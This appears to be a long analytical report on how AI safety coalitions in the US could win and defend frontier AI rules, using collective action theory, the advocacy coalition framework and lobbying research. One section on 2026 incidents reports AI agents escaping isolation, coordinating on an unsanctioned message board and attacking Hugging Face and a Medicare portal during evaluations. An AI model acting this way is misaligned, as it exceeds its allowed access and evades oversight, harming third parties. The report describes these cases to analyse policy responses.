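# How coalitions supporting AI safety could build lasting political capacity

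## Concentrated and diffuse interests in AI policy

AI safety, as a political cause, is the effort to have governments impose binding rules on developers of advanced artificial intelligence to reduce the risk of grave accidents and misuse. These rules would mainly cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. Typical proposals would require those companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release, report accidents to a public authority, and hold back any model whose safeguards fall short. The safety coalition consists of the groups that press for such rules, whatever their other aims. The industry coalition, made up of companies, investors and allied groups, opposes them and presses for light rules that are uniform across the country. Most of the evidence on how such contests go comes from the United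 States.

The coalitions differ in how much each member has at stake. Almost everyone would gain a little from a good safety rule, but hardly anyone thinks about it day to day. Political scientists use the term "diffuse interest" for a large group whose members each gain or lose a little. A frontier developer could lose billions of dollars from the same rule, so developers are a concentrated interest, a small group whose members each gain or lose a lot.

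A group has political capacity when it can win policy decisions and keep defending them for years, which takes people, money, organization, allies and access to officials. A single win takes much less. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 US federal issues for four years and found that lobbying on 62 of them lasted at least six years, counting the years before the study began. One president changed the policy on building roads in national forests, and his successor partly reversed it. Congress voted to phase out the federal estate tax, and supporters and opponents of the tax both resumed lobbying. There were exceptions. For example, a law to reduce needle injuries in hospitals passed without an opposing vote, and nobody then tried to repeal it. A law on frontier AI would have rich opponents from its first day, so the estate tax is probably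 the better comparison.

### Why five firms organize and 200 million people do not

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) gave the standard explanation of why large groups so often lose to small ones. He argued that, contrary to what social scientists had mostly assumed, people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal and the means. When a group wins a law, the benefits reach every member, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore does best by leaving the campaign to others, and if they all reason that way, no one campaigns.

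A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a safety rule is worth $50 each to 200 million people and would lose five firms $2 billion each, so both sides have $10 billion at stake. Suppose also that every $1 million spent lobbying for or against the rule shifts its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point.

A firm that spends $1 million against the rule cuts its expected loss by $2 million (0.001 × $2 billion), twice what it spent, even if no other firm helps. A citizen who gives $20 to the campaign for the rule raises the chance of passage by two millionths of a percentage point. Her own expected gain is $50 times that, or a ten-thousandth of a cent. The expected gain for all 200 million people together is $200, so her donation is an excellent investment for the group even though she gets almost none of her $20 back.

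The firms have a milder form of the same problem. The $1 million saves the industry $10 million, but four-fifths of that goes to the other firms. A firm acting alone would stop spending once another $1 million changed the odds by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, though the five together would gain from spending until it changed them by less than a hundredth. But five firms can meet, see who has paid and make a deal. If one has far more at stake than the rest, it may pay for most of the effort itself, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

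Large groups do sometimes organize. In *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry, Olson (2008) argues that a group will ultimately be able to act collectively if it is small or if it has selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has paid a share of the cost. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organizations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives and insurers pay out. Doctors' and lawyers' associations offer journals, certification, referrals and insurance. People join for these reasons, and the lobbying is a by-product.

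In the example, suppose an association charges $40 a year, gives its members an insurance discount worth $60, and spends $10 of each member's dues on lobbying. Joining now saves each member $20, whatever happens to the rule. If one person in a hundred joins, the association has 2 million members and $20 million a year for lobbying. The difficulty is finding a benefit that people want and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere, and Olson noted that established, well-placed groups find one more easily than others. The unemployed, for example, have no workplace to picket, and no major country has most of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for consumers.

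AI politics fits Olson's model poorly in two ways. First, some people who fear a catastrophe from AI give far more than their own $50 could justify. Olson conceded that altruists might act for a common interest, but he thought this had little practical importance, and he said his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic bodies. Second, the firms are divided. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit on the safety side, according to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics. It is as if one of the five firms were paying for the citizens' campaign. Investors on the industry side interpret this less generously, arguing that regulation entrenches the companies already in the lead.

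### Which kinds of rules pass, and when

Congress has many times made a few companies pay to protect everybody else, including with laws on cars, drugs and clean air, and Olson's logic alone can't explain this. The political scientist James Q. Wilson wanted a theory that could. He had sent students into government agencies to test economists' theories of regulation, in particular "capture" theory, which holds that regulators end up serving the industry they regulate. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts that he thought such theories misguided. In the concluding chapter of the book that came out of this work in 1980, Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who gains. The non-AI examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a table hosted by Stanford University; the AI cases are illustrations.

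| Type | Who pays | Who gains | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Many, a little each | Few, a lot each | River and harbor works | A federal law freeing AI companies from state rules |
| Interest group politics | Few, a lot each | Few, a lot each | Telecommunications | Payments to artists and publishers for training data |
| Majoritarian politics | Many, a little each | Many, a little each | Higher welfare spending | Tax-funded AI courses for all workers |
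| Entrepreneurial politics | Few, a lot each | Many, a little each | Closing loopholes | Mandatory safety tests for frontier models |

Wilson's scheme classifies particular changes in policy, so AI policy as a whole has no single type. Gustavsson stressed this point in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) when he compared Wilson with Theodore Lowi, who had classified policies by the kind of coercion they involve. A safety rule belongs under entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would bear the costs of testing and delay while everyone would benefit from the lower risk. A bill for preemption (a higher government's law that stops lower governments from making or enforcing their own) is client politics, where Wilson expected the small group that benefits to get its way quietly. Safety groups may have to deal with both kinds of politics in the same session of Congress.

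Wilson argued that entrepreneurial laws pass through the work of a policy entrepreneur, such as a senator, journalist or campaigner, who uses a scandal or disaster to rouse people who normally pay no attention. The entrepreneur puts the industry on the defensive and ties the bill to a cause few politicians will vote against, such as child safety. Wins should therefore come in bursts. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who study corporate scandals, find that scandals often mobilize the public against big business. However, the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* describes scandals' record of producing new policy as mixed, especially in the United States.

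The same arithmetic explains what happens after the burst. Suppose the invented rule has passed, and the firms ask the regulator for an exemption worth $20 million to each of them, at a cost of 50 cents to each citizen. The firms will send lawyers and the citizens will not notice, and there may be twenty such requests a year. Exemptions, thin budgets and slow enforcement can weaken a rule in this way without any vote to repeal it. Wilson did not think this decline was inevitable. Agency staff with their own professional standards, the courts, and watchdog groups with a steady income can all hold a regulator to its purpose. The years after a law passes are therefore at least as important to the safety coalition as the campaign for it.

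### How weak interests win

Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, went further than Wilson and denied that concentrated interests usually dominate. He argued that Olson's followers have focused on the wrong obstacle. Groups such as consumers, patients and retired people have found ways to organize, and their harder task is legitimation, which means convincing legislators that their aims deserve more weight than the industry's. In his account, they start with an advantage, because a legislator assumes that a drug company is motivated by profit and is readier to believe a patients' group that makes the same request.

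Trumbull argued that weak interests turn this advantage into policy through "legitimacy coalitions" of activists, regulators and some part of industry, held together by a story about the public good. The story is usually that more people should have access to something or that people need protection from harm. His main cases are farm policy in Europe and pharmaceutical policy in the United States, where he judged industry to have been weaker than most scholars suppose.

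The farm case is open to dispute, since economists commonly present European farm subsidies as a victory of a small group, the farmers, over everyone who buys food or pays taxes. A theory built on cases where weak interests prevailed also cannot show how often they fail. The point about allies is stronger, and it applies to both sides in AI policy. The safety coalition appeals to protection and has a partner inside the industry, Anthropic. The industry coalition appeals to access, arguing that AI brings abundance and regulation holds it back, and it too can look for consumer or patient groups to make that argument.

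### What money buys

Olson and Wilson reasoned from incentives and Trumbull from selected cases, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues tried to measure lobbying. Earlier studies had relied on famous fights, so Baumgartner's team drew a random sample of issues, weighted toward the busiest organizations, by asking Washington lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently. Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and sorted the participants into 214 "sides", each consisting of everyone who sought the same outcome.

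Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent. Resources explained less than five percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Corporations averaged about $1 million in lobbying expenses, compared with about $178,000 for citizens' groups.

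The inequality mattered so little partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Telephone companies that wanted to end a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups to give it, as one participant put it, "a human face". The House passed the bill with two votes against, but it still failed because the Senate ran out of time and the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable disappeared. Six years later, the courts gave opponents of the tax most of what they wanted.

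The other reason is that a strong push by one side prompts the other to mobilize. On issues where policy did not change, the resources of the two sides tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.44). Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance, and the results there are less encouraging for groups with little money. The richer side won six times out of seven when it was defending existing policy, and got some change in five of the twelve cases where it wanted change. These numbers are small, but they fit the study's broader finding that existing policy is hard to change, whichever side is trying. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues, although the changes that did occur were more often large than small.

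The White House had more influence on policy than any lobby. In the researchers' model, defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was.

These results suggest that the safety coalition need not match the companies' spending, provided the gap does not become extreme, and that any law it wins would benefit from the advantage that defenders of existing policy have. However, the interviews took place years before the creation of super PACs, the committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The sample also leaned toward issues before Congress and probably undercounted fights inside agencies, where the erosion Wilson described would happen. The researchers warned that existing policy already reflects the lobbying of earlier decades, and that many issues never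 come up at all. A young coalition with few staff will also be unable to contest every issue. In a later article Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, wrote that business does well when it is unopposed or when its opponents "can't fight every battle".

### The two sides in December 2026

The industry's main political organization is Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded mostly by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its backers and those of its ally, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, want one federal law in place of state rules, and Stan (2026) described in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* an effort to punish supporters of state rules at the polls. On the safety side, Gage lists three main spenders: Public First, which Anthropic largely funds; Guardrails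 Alliance, which draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions; and Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. The last two care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, but there is still no binding federal law on frontier AI. Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress will lapse. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, so President Trump will face an opposition Congress for his last two years, starting in January 2027. Any AI bill it passes will need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law.

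## The advocacy coalition framework

Control of Congress changes in January 2027, but most of the people fighting over AI rules will stay the same. In the 1980s, the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain conflicts like this, in which the same opponents fight over the same subject for years. An advocacy coalition is a set of people and organizations that share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over years to turn them into law. The framework starts from what people believe, rather than from what each person stands to gain or lose, as Olson did, and it treats a law as an expression of the winning coalition's beliefs.

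Many researchers besides its creators have used the theory. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued 161 applications from 2007 to 2014, by more than 130 first authors in 25 countries. Environment and energy was the most common subject.

### Subsystems, beliefs and coordination

The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of a subject, a territory and everyone who tries to influence policy on that subject there. Older studies had looked mainly at legislative committees, agencies and interest groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added scientists, consultants and journalists, as Weible and Nohrstedt explain in *The advocacy coalition framework*, a 2012 overview. American federal AI policy is one subsystem. It contains smaller ones, such as AI policy in California, and overlaps with energy policy because data centers need power.

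Nobody can weigh every fact, so people simplify by relying on beliefs, which come at three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values that apply to every subject, such as how far a government may limit freedom to prevent harm. Policy core beliefs are about what is wrong in one policy area and who should fix it, such as the view that AI companies cannot be trusted to test their own models. Secondary beliefs are about how to achieve policy goals, such as whether a company should report an accident within three days or fifteen. The deeper the belief, the harder it is to change. Brooks (2018), in *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to understand EU pharmaceutical policy*, quotes a description of change at the deepest level as "akin to religious conversion". Beliefs also affect how people interpret evidence. When a company publishes an account of its own model's misbehavior, a safety campaigner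 is likely to see proof of danger, while an investor is likely to see proof that voluntary disclosure works.

Allies can coordinate weakly, by exchanging information or adjusting their actions to suit a shared goal, or strongly, by making and carrying out a joint plan. The law sometimes permits only weak coordination. For example, an American super PAC may not plan its spending with the candidates it supports.

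Olson would ask why anyone makes the effort to coordinate. Weible and Nohrstedt give three reasons: people who already agree can work together easily, weak coordination takes little effort, and people fear their opponents. The third reason rests on the assumption that people remember losses better than gains and so come to exaggerate both the power and the malice of the other side, a tendency that Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin named the "devil shift" in 1987. Activists who exaggerate the threat from their opponents also exaggerate the harm of doing nothing, which gives them more reason to coordinate.

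These answers work better for professionals than for the public. In the earlier example, a citizen would have to overrate the stakes by a factor of 20 million for her $20 gift to be worth it to her. Salaried staff at two advocacy groups need far less persuading to share a draft. The framework's users seem to accept this limit. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) write in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* that this literature treats ordinary citizens as a coalition's supporters rather than its members.

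The devil shift also makes compromise harder, which creates a role for policy brokers, whose main concern is to limit the conflict and reach a reasonable settlement. A broker can come from any kind of organization. A committee chair who wants some AI bill to pass, and cares less about which one, would qualify. Technical evidence that doesn't persuade the opposing coalition may still persuade a broker, and that can be enough to change policy, at least for a while.

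Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith advised researchers to follow a subsystem for at least ten years to see how a decision turned out, how its opponents reacted and whether anybody learned from it. By that standard, it is too early to judge any strategy in AI politics by its results.

### What the framework predicts about alliances

The advocacy coalition framework predicts that when a dispute concerns policy core beliefs, the line-up of allies and opponents will hold for about a decade. It also predicts that allies will agree substantially on policy core beliefs and less on secondary matters, and that they will give up secondary positions before admitting any weakness in the core. Another hypothesis is that leaders of "purposive" groups, which people join for a cause, have less freedom in what they say than leaders of "material" groups, which people join for economic benefit. A trade association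 can give up a principle for a tax break and please its members, but a safety group that made a similar trade might lose its members.

The evidence on these points is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt report that some coalitions stayed together over time while others lost members to the opposing side. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) review later work and write that many applications confirm the expected pattern of agreement, though some found that allies agreed more on details than on core beliefs. The idea that people coordinate with those who share their beliefs has broader support, especially where two coalitions are in open conflict.

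The hypothesis about leaders has fared worse in a recent case. After the Second World War, about 1.6 million tonnes of munitions went into German waters, and for decades the government removed them only when there was immediate danger. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, used interviews and documents to follow the issue from 2000 to 2021. They found that leaders of both kinds may be constrained when they speak to their own side's motives and freer when they speak to the other side's. If that holds for AI, a safety group could easily argue that testing would help American firms win customers, but would struggle to concede that it had overstated a risk. A developer could talk about safety at length, but would find it much harder to tell investors to expect lower profits.

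### Routes to major change

In this scheme a policy change is major if it alters the policy core of a government program and minor if it alters only secondary aspects. Weible and Nohrstedt describe four routes to major change:

- An external event, such as an election or a recession, comes from outside the subsystem and largely beyond its members' control.
- An internal event happens within the subject itself. People assign blame more readily after internal events than after external ones.
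- Learning changes what coalition members believe. Learning between opponents should be most likely at a middling level of conflict, on questions with accepted data, and in a forum prestigious enough to draw experts from both sides.
- A negotiated agreement usually needs a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the present situation unacceptable and neither has anywhere else to take its case.

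In the original theory, major change required an external shock. In the newer version, it requires at least one of the four routes, but none is sufficient because a coalition still has to exploit the opening. Weible and Nohrstedt acknowledged that how coalitions do this remained largely unexplained.

AI policy has not yet reached a hurting stalemate, because safety groups that fail in Congress can turn to state legislatures, and companies that lose in the states can ask Congress to preempt state laws. Another of the framework's hypotheses is that the core of a program will survive as long as the coalition that created it stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes a change. A state safety law could therefore last through several governors and still be preempted by Congress.

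Learning also looks like a limited route to policy change. Researchers can count failed safety tests, but they have no accepted way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and company staff and their critics dispute what the tests mean.

The agency in charge of an issue can matter as much as any of this, as Brooks found in a European dispute. From 2001 to 2011, drug companies and their allies campaigned to loosen the EU's ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public. The European Commission's enterprise directorate, which was responsible for medicines, supported them. In a 2008 consultation, only 7 percent of healthcare organizations, 11 percent of regulators and none of the consumer organizations supported letting companies inform patients directly, but the Commission published a proposal for it anyway. In 2009, however, the Commission moved medicines to its health directorate,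 which opposed the change, and in 2014 it withdrew the proposal. The Commission had judged its enterprise directorate inadequate during the H1N1 flu crisis, and most member states already gave medicines to their health ministries. The industry's opponents had not engineered the move.

### Mapping the two AI coalitions

Members of the safety coalition might state their policy core beliefs roughly as follows. Developers are building systems whose dangerous abilities they cannot reliably foresee or control. Each company is under pressure to release before its rivals, so none can be left to police itself. Government should set binding rules, require outside testing, and have the power to block a model's release. States should be free to act while Congress does not.

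Members of the industry coalition believe that AI will make people richer and healthier, and that delaying it or letting China take the lead would be the worse mistake. They argue that existing law already covers fraud and injury, whatever tool the offender used, and that fifty sets of state rules would burden start-ups most and protect large companies that can afford the lawyers. They want Congress to write one light national standard and leave technical safeguards to developers.

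The sharpest disagreement is over who should fix the problem. The safety coalition agrees on that point but is divided over whether the main problem is catastrophe or who controls AI. This division hardly matters for rules that address both concerns, such as mandatory accident reporting, but it would matter for a rule that made AI safer by concentrating it in two or three closely supervised companies.

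Sabatier and Weible later listed six resources that coalitions use. Here is a rough rating of both sides in December 2026.

| Resource | Safety coalition | Industry coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Medium: allies in state governments, sponsors of bills in Congress | Medium: no binding federal limits on frontier AI, but no federal preemption law either |
| Public opinion | Strong but shallow: wide support for rules, little daily attention | Weak on regulation, stronger on the benefits of AI |
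| Information | Medium: outside evaluators who rely on companies for access | Strong: developers hold the models and the records |
| Mobilizable supporters | Weak to medium: small memberships, larger allies such as teachers' unions | Weak: very many users, few of them likely to campaign |
| Money | Medium: large gifts, heavily dependent on Anthropic | Strong: rich investors and executives |
| Leadership | Medium: skilled specialists, divided over priorities | Medium: one clear aim, but developers who disagree in public |

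Legal authority probably matters most, since the theory defines a dominant coalition as one whose members hold the power to decide. Neither the industry nor the safety coalition has that power in Washington. The lack of a federal law hurts the industry less than the safety coalition, although the state rules the industry dislikes stay in force in the meantime.

### The AI incidents of 2026

A series of accidents in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave the safety coalition the kind of opening the framework describes. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about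 700 had joined the attack. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Anthropic (2026) disclosed its own cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, including actions by its model Claude on websites run by US government agencies.

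In the framework's terms these were internal events, because they happened within AI policy and involved the companies whose conduct was in dispute, though for legislators they were outside shocks that they had neither planned nor caused. That distinction helps to explain why the reaction was largely about blame. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

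New law has come more slowly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of them enacted. All three would allow the government to block dangerous models, and one, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That clause seems to respond to the summer's incidents, but it is hard to say how much they contributed overall, because members of Congress had been introducing AI bills all year. All three proposals would also put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The European drug case gives safety groups reason to care about where the regulator sits as much as about its powers.

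The companies also made some concessions. Anthropic stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no one pass a limit without first proving that their safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Brockman also helps to fund Leading the Future's campaign against state AI rules. The two positions are consistent if he believes that developers should set the limits. In that case, he has conceded something about the danger without changing his view of who should deal with it, and the framework would predict that the first concession comes before the second.

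The incidents have so far led to investigations, a lawsuit, draft bills and voluntary steps, but they have not changed the policy core of federal law. Only a few months have passed, and the new Congress amounts to a second shock, this one external. Whether the safety coalition can use either shock depends on resources it had before the incidents, such as bill drafters and friendly committee staff.

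### A campaign against the drinks industry

Ireland's alcohol law shows a cause-based coalition using such resources against a rich and organized industry. In October 2013 the government announced a package of minimum prices, separate display of alcohol in shops, advertising limits and new labels. It became law five years later. In *Coordination, framing and innovation*, Lesch and McCambridge (2021) studied how this happened, using 131 documents produced by advocates (their table adds up to 121), 464 newspaper articles and 18 interviews.

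Alcohol Action Ireland, a small charity, had worked on alcohol policy since 2003. In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland set up its own alcohol policy group, led by a liver specialist, Frank Murray. In March 2015 the two bodies launched an alliance that grew out of a British model and brought together 62 organizations. One advocate described the earlier campaign as a lone voice with a limited budget. The doctors brought authority and public-relations skill. A steering group ran strategy and circulated a list of contacts, so that a journalist with a question about cancer would reach the Irish Cancer Society. Sympathetic politicians asked for as many logos as possible on the alliance's material, because that made the alliance hard to ignore.

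The advocates talked about the harm from alcohol and said little about the measures. Liver doctors could speak confidently about their patients but were less convincing on how a village shop should arrange its shelves, which was what the retailers wanted to argue about. Health harms appeared in 70 percent of the articles, and the industry's economic case in 36 percent. Every press release and infographic cited three alcohol-related deaths a day, and the alliance gave politicians the numbers for their own constituencies.

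Many of the staff had worked in politics or journalism, and they drew on lessons from Ireland's ban on smoking in enclosed public places. They gave friendly legislators amendments to strengthen the bill, so that they were not always defending it, and won mandatory cancer warnings that way. They also used a new public lobbying register to supply material for newspaper stories about the drinks companies. The government dropped its plan to phase out alcohol sponsorship of sport and exempted small rural shops from the display rules, but all four parts of the package passed.

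These findings fit the framework but are weaker evidence than a strict test would provide. Lesch and McCambridge set out to build theory from a single success. Twelve of their 18 interviewees were advocates, who had good reason to think their work had mattered, and some were recalling events from more than five years earlier. No political party opposed the law, a large advantage that AI safety lacks in the United States. The alliance could also count deaths. The 2026 incidents give AI campaigners concrete cases for the first time, but the harm they fear most has not happened, so nobody can break it down by constituency.

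### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long complained that the framework neglects self-interest. Brooks notes that its founders disagreed about how to treat profit. One view treats a company's pursuit of profit as a fairly fixed core belief, which would make the company a stable opponent. The other treats it as a motive that lets the company change sides whenever its interests change. Which view is right matters a great deal for Anthropic, whose money supports the safety coalition and whose business is frontier AI. Pechmann and Hinkel propose adding "material beliefs", meaning beliefs about short-term benefits to oneself or one's group, to the framework's hierarchy of beliefs. In their case, which concerns munitions on the seabed, hopes of financial gain or political influence at first helped to keep the munitions there. Later those interests came to match environmental aims, and the rival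 camps began to work together.

A related criticism is that shared beliefs are not enough to make people coordinate. Wesche and colleagues closely analyzed 45 articles, selected from more than 700, and found that trust and access to resources also matter. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* objects that the theory gives emotion no independent role, which could be a serious gap in disputes about morality and identity.

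Critics have also called the framework a theory of old, two-sided disputes in rich democracies. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible 2025), an open-access volume reviewing three decades of work, responds mainly by widening the range of cases. It includes chapters on oil and gas policy in Ghana, the place of democracy in policy beliefs, and how national coalitions use their resources to influence state decisions.

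Ingold and colleagues' chapter on new subsystems matters most for AI. They surveyed organizations in three young Swiss disputes, over fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste, and antibiotic resistance. Organizations that shared core beliefs often disagreed about which measures to adopt, and many coordinated with organizations that held different beliefs. In the antibiotics dispute, a small group that opposed market-based measures reported 24 percent of the possible ties to the larger group. Members of the larger group reported only 16 percent of the possible ties among themselves. Ingold and colleagues conclude that a subsystem's maturity is a matter of degree, and that early alliances may be short-lived or based purely on convenience. They also argue that some contrary findings in older subsystems may come from how researchers define and measure the levels of belief.

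AI policy fits the criteria for a new subsystem fairly well. The issue is recent, Congress has passed no binding law on frontier AI, and Washington and the states dispute who should act. The safety coalition's current allies may therefore be less committed to it than the framework's ten-year rule suggests, and some of its opponents may be easier to win over. The fracking dispute looked most like a mature subsystem, and it was also the one in which a specific ban was under consideration. A federal bill with a real chance of passing might show fairly quickly which AI alliances rest on shared beliefs.

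## The case for experts, staff and small specialist groups

Many safety advocates think a coalition whose alliances are new and uncertain should spend its money on a small number of skilled people rather than on recruiting the public. They want more lobbyists, bill drafters, congressional aides and policy researchers, supported by small groups that each speak for one part of the public. They believe that officials already trust the coalition's experts, and that a badly run mass movement could destroy that trust.

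### Leicht's argument against a movement

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest version of this case in September 2025, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, were about to publish a book for general readers, and PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt frontier AI development, was gaining support. Leicht thought such efforts would probably do the cause more harm than good.

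He argued that a movement needs a demand that stays the same, because people who join for one goal tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. The campaign to take Britain out of the European Union held together people with very different grievances by asking for one thing. AI safety specialists often change their requests because the technology keeps changing. By 2025, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have been demanding a limit that developers had long since passed.

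A movement also needs to see that it is winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could count the deaths. Nobody can measure how far the risk of extinction has fallen, so the leaders of an AI movement would struggle to justify a new demand to their members. Leicht expected that better-known causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies, would then pull the movement away from safety.

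Leicht also worried that sponsored support looks fake. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht attributed the vote to public opposition, voiced by the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which senators took to be genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about the many others who may feel the same. If the industry can show that a foundation recruited those 5,000, the politician learns little from their calls about what anyone else thinks. Leicht expected protesters to damage the experts' reputation, a claim that experiments on protest have tested.

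Leicht recommended a mix of narrow groups rather than a movement, with each group speaking credibly for a real constituency on an issue it already cares about, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His example was Encode, a youth organization that had made progress on legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A group like this has one subject, so other causes can't easily take it over, and its mistakes don't discredit safety researchers. This approach also fits Olson's argument that small groups with something specific to gain organize more easily than the public at large.

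Some of these premises look weaker now. The details of safety proposals change quickly, but the demand for outside testing has lasted through several generations of models, and a movement could keep making it while specialists adjust the thresholds. The public can also now count the AI incidents of 2026, although accident totals don't measure the chance of a catastrophe. The moratorium vote is awkward for the argument too, because by Leicht's own account public anger won it, and a strategy built on experts needs that anger but doesn't produce it.

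Encode doesn't fit Leicht's argument as neatly as he suggests. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, so it was already working on the wider safety agenda. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, saying it wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode was small and had a constituency, but it still faced the suspicion that Leicht feared a movement would attract.

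### Lobbying as a subsidy

For experts to be more useful than marchers, they need some way to affect what legislators do. Political scientists used to explain lobbying as either a trade, in which groups give money for votes, or persuasion, in which they change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that neither account fits how lobbyists behave, because they spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them and seldom approach the undecided, whose votes would be worth buying or changing. The sums are also strangely small. One careful study found that farm groups won votes on the 1985 and 1990 farm bills by raising their contributions by $180 and $130.

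Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbyists subsidize their allies in the legislature. To influence a bill, a legislator has to do work such as drafting amendments, negotiating and winning over colleagues. No office has enough time and staff to do this on every issue its member cares about, but a lobbyist specializes in one or two. The lobbyist can therefore supply policy analysis, news of what other players are planning, and labor such as speechwriting. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, but it lets the office do more to act on them.

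The model makes few assumptions and treats a legislator's staff time like a household budget. In an invented example, two members of Congress each have 100 staff hours a month for legislation. Smith always gives 20% of the time to AI, and Jones gives 50%. A lobbyist writes material that saves each office 10 hours of work on AI. Each office now has the equivalent of 110 hours, so Smith's AI work rises from 20 hours to 22 and Jones's from 50 to 55. Of the 20 hours saved, 13 go to other subjects, but the lobbyist gains five hours of AI work from Jones, the stronger ally, and only two from Smith.

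She does better with a matching grant, which is how Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works. Suppose she contributes an hour for every hour an office spends on AI. Smith still spends 20 hours and gets 40 hours' worth of progress, while Jones spends 50 and gets 100. None of her help ends up supporting other subjects, because an office gets it only by working on AI. An office more willing to swap one issue for another would also move some of its time from other work to AI.

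The theory explains why legislators welcome groups that have no campaign money and no voters to mobilize, since these groups can supply research as well as anyone. Citizens' groups often have an advantage because officials and journalists trust their studies more than a trade association's. The theory also implies that lobbyists should favor allies who can get the most done, such as committee leaders. Evidence on staff is consistent with the theory. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used House records from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs and the newest members.

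Congress has so little expertise on AI that a subsidy should be unusually valuable. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin 2026) reported in October 2026 that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. In a typical office, the aide who handles AI also covers several other subjects. A safety group with three good analysts could do a large share of the AI work for a committee chair who already agrees with it. But the industry can offer the same help with far more analysts, and its engineers know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. A subsidy also works only with existing allies, so it does nothing in an office with no view on frontier AI.

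### Whose views congressional staff hear

Aides also tell legislators what voters want, and they are often wrong. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes invited the top policy aides in every House and Senate office to take a survey in August 2016. They asked each aide to guess what share of people in the office's district or state supported each of five policies, and compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys.

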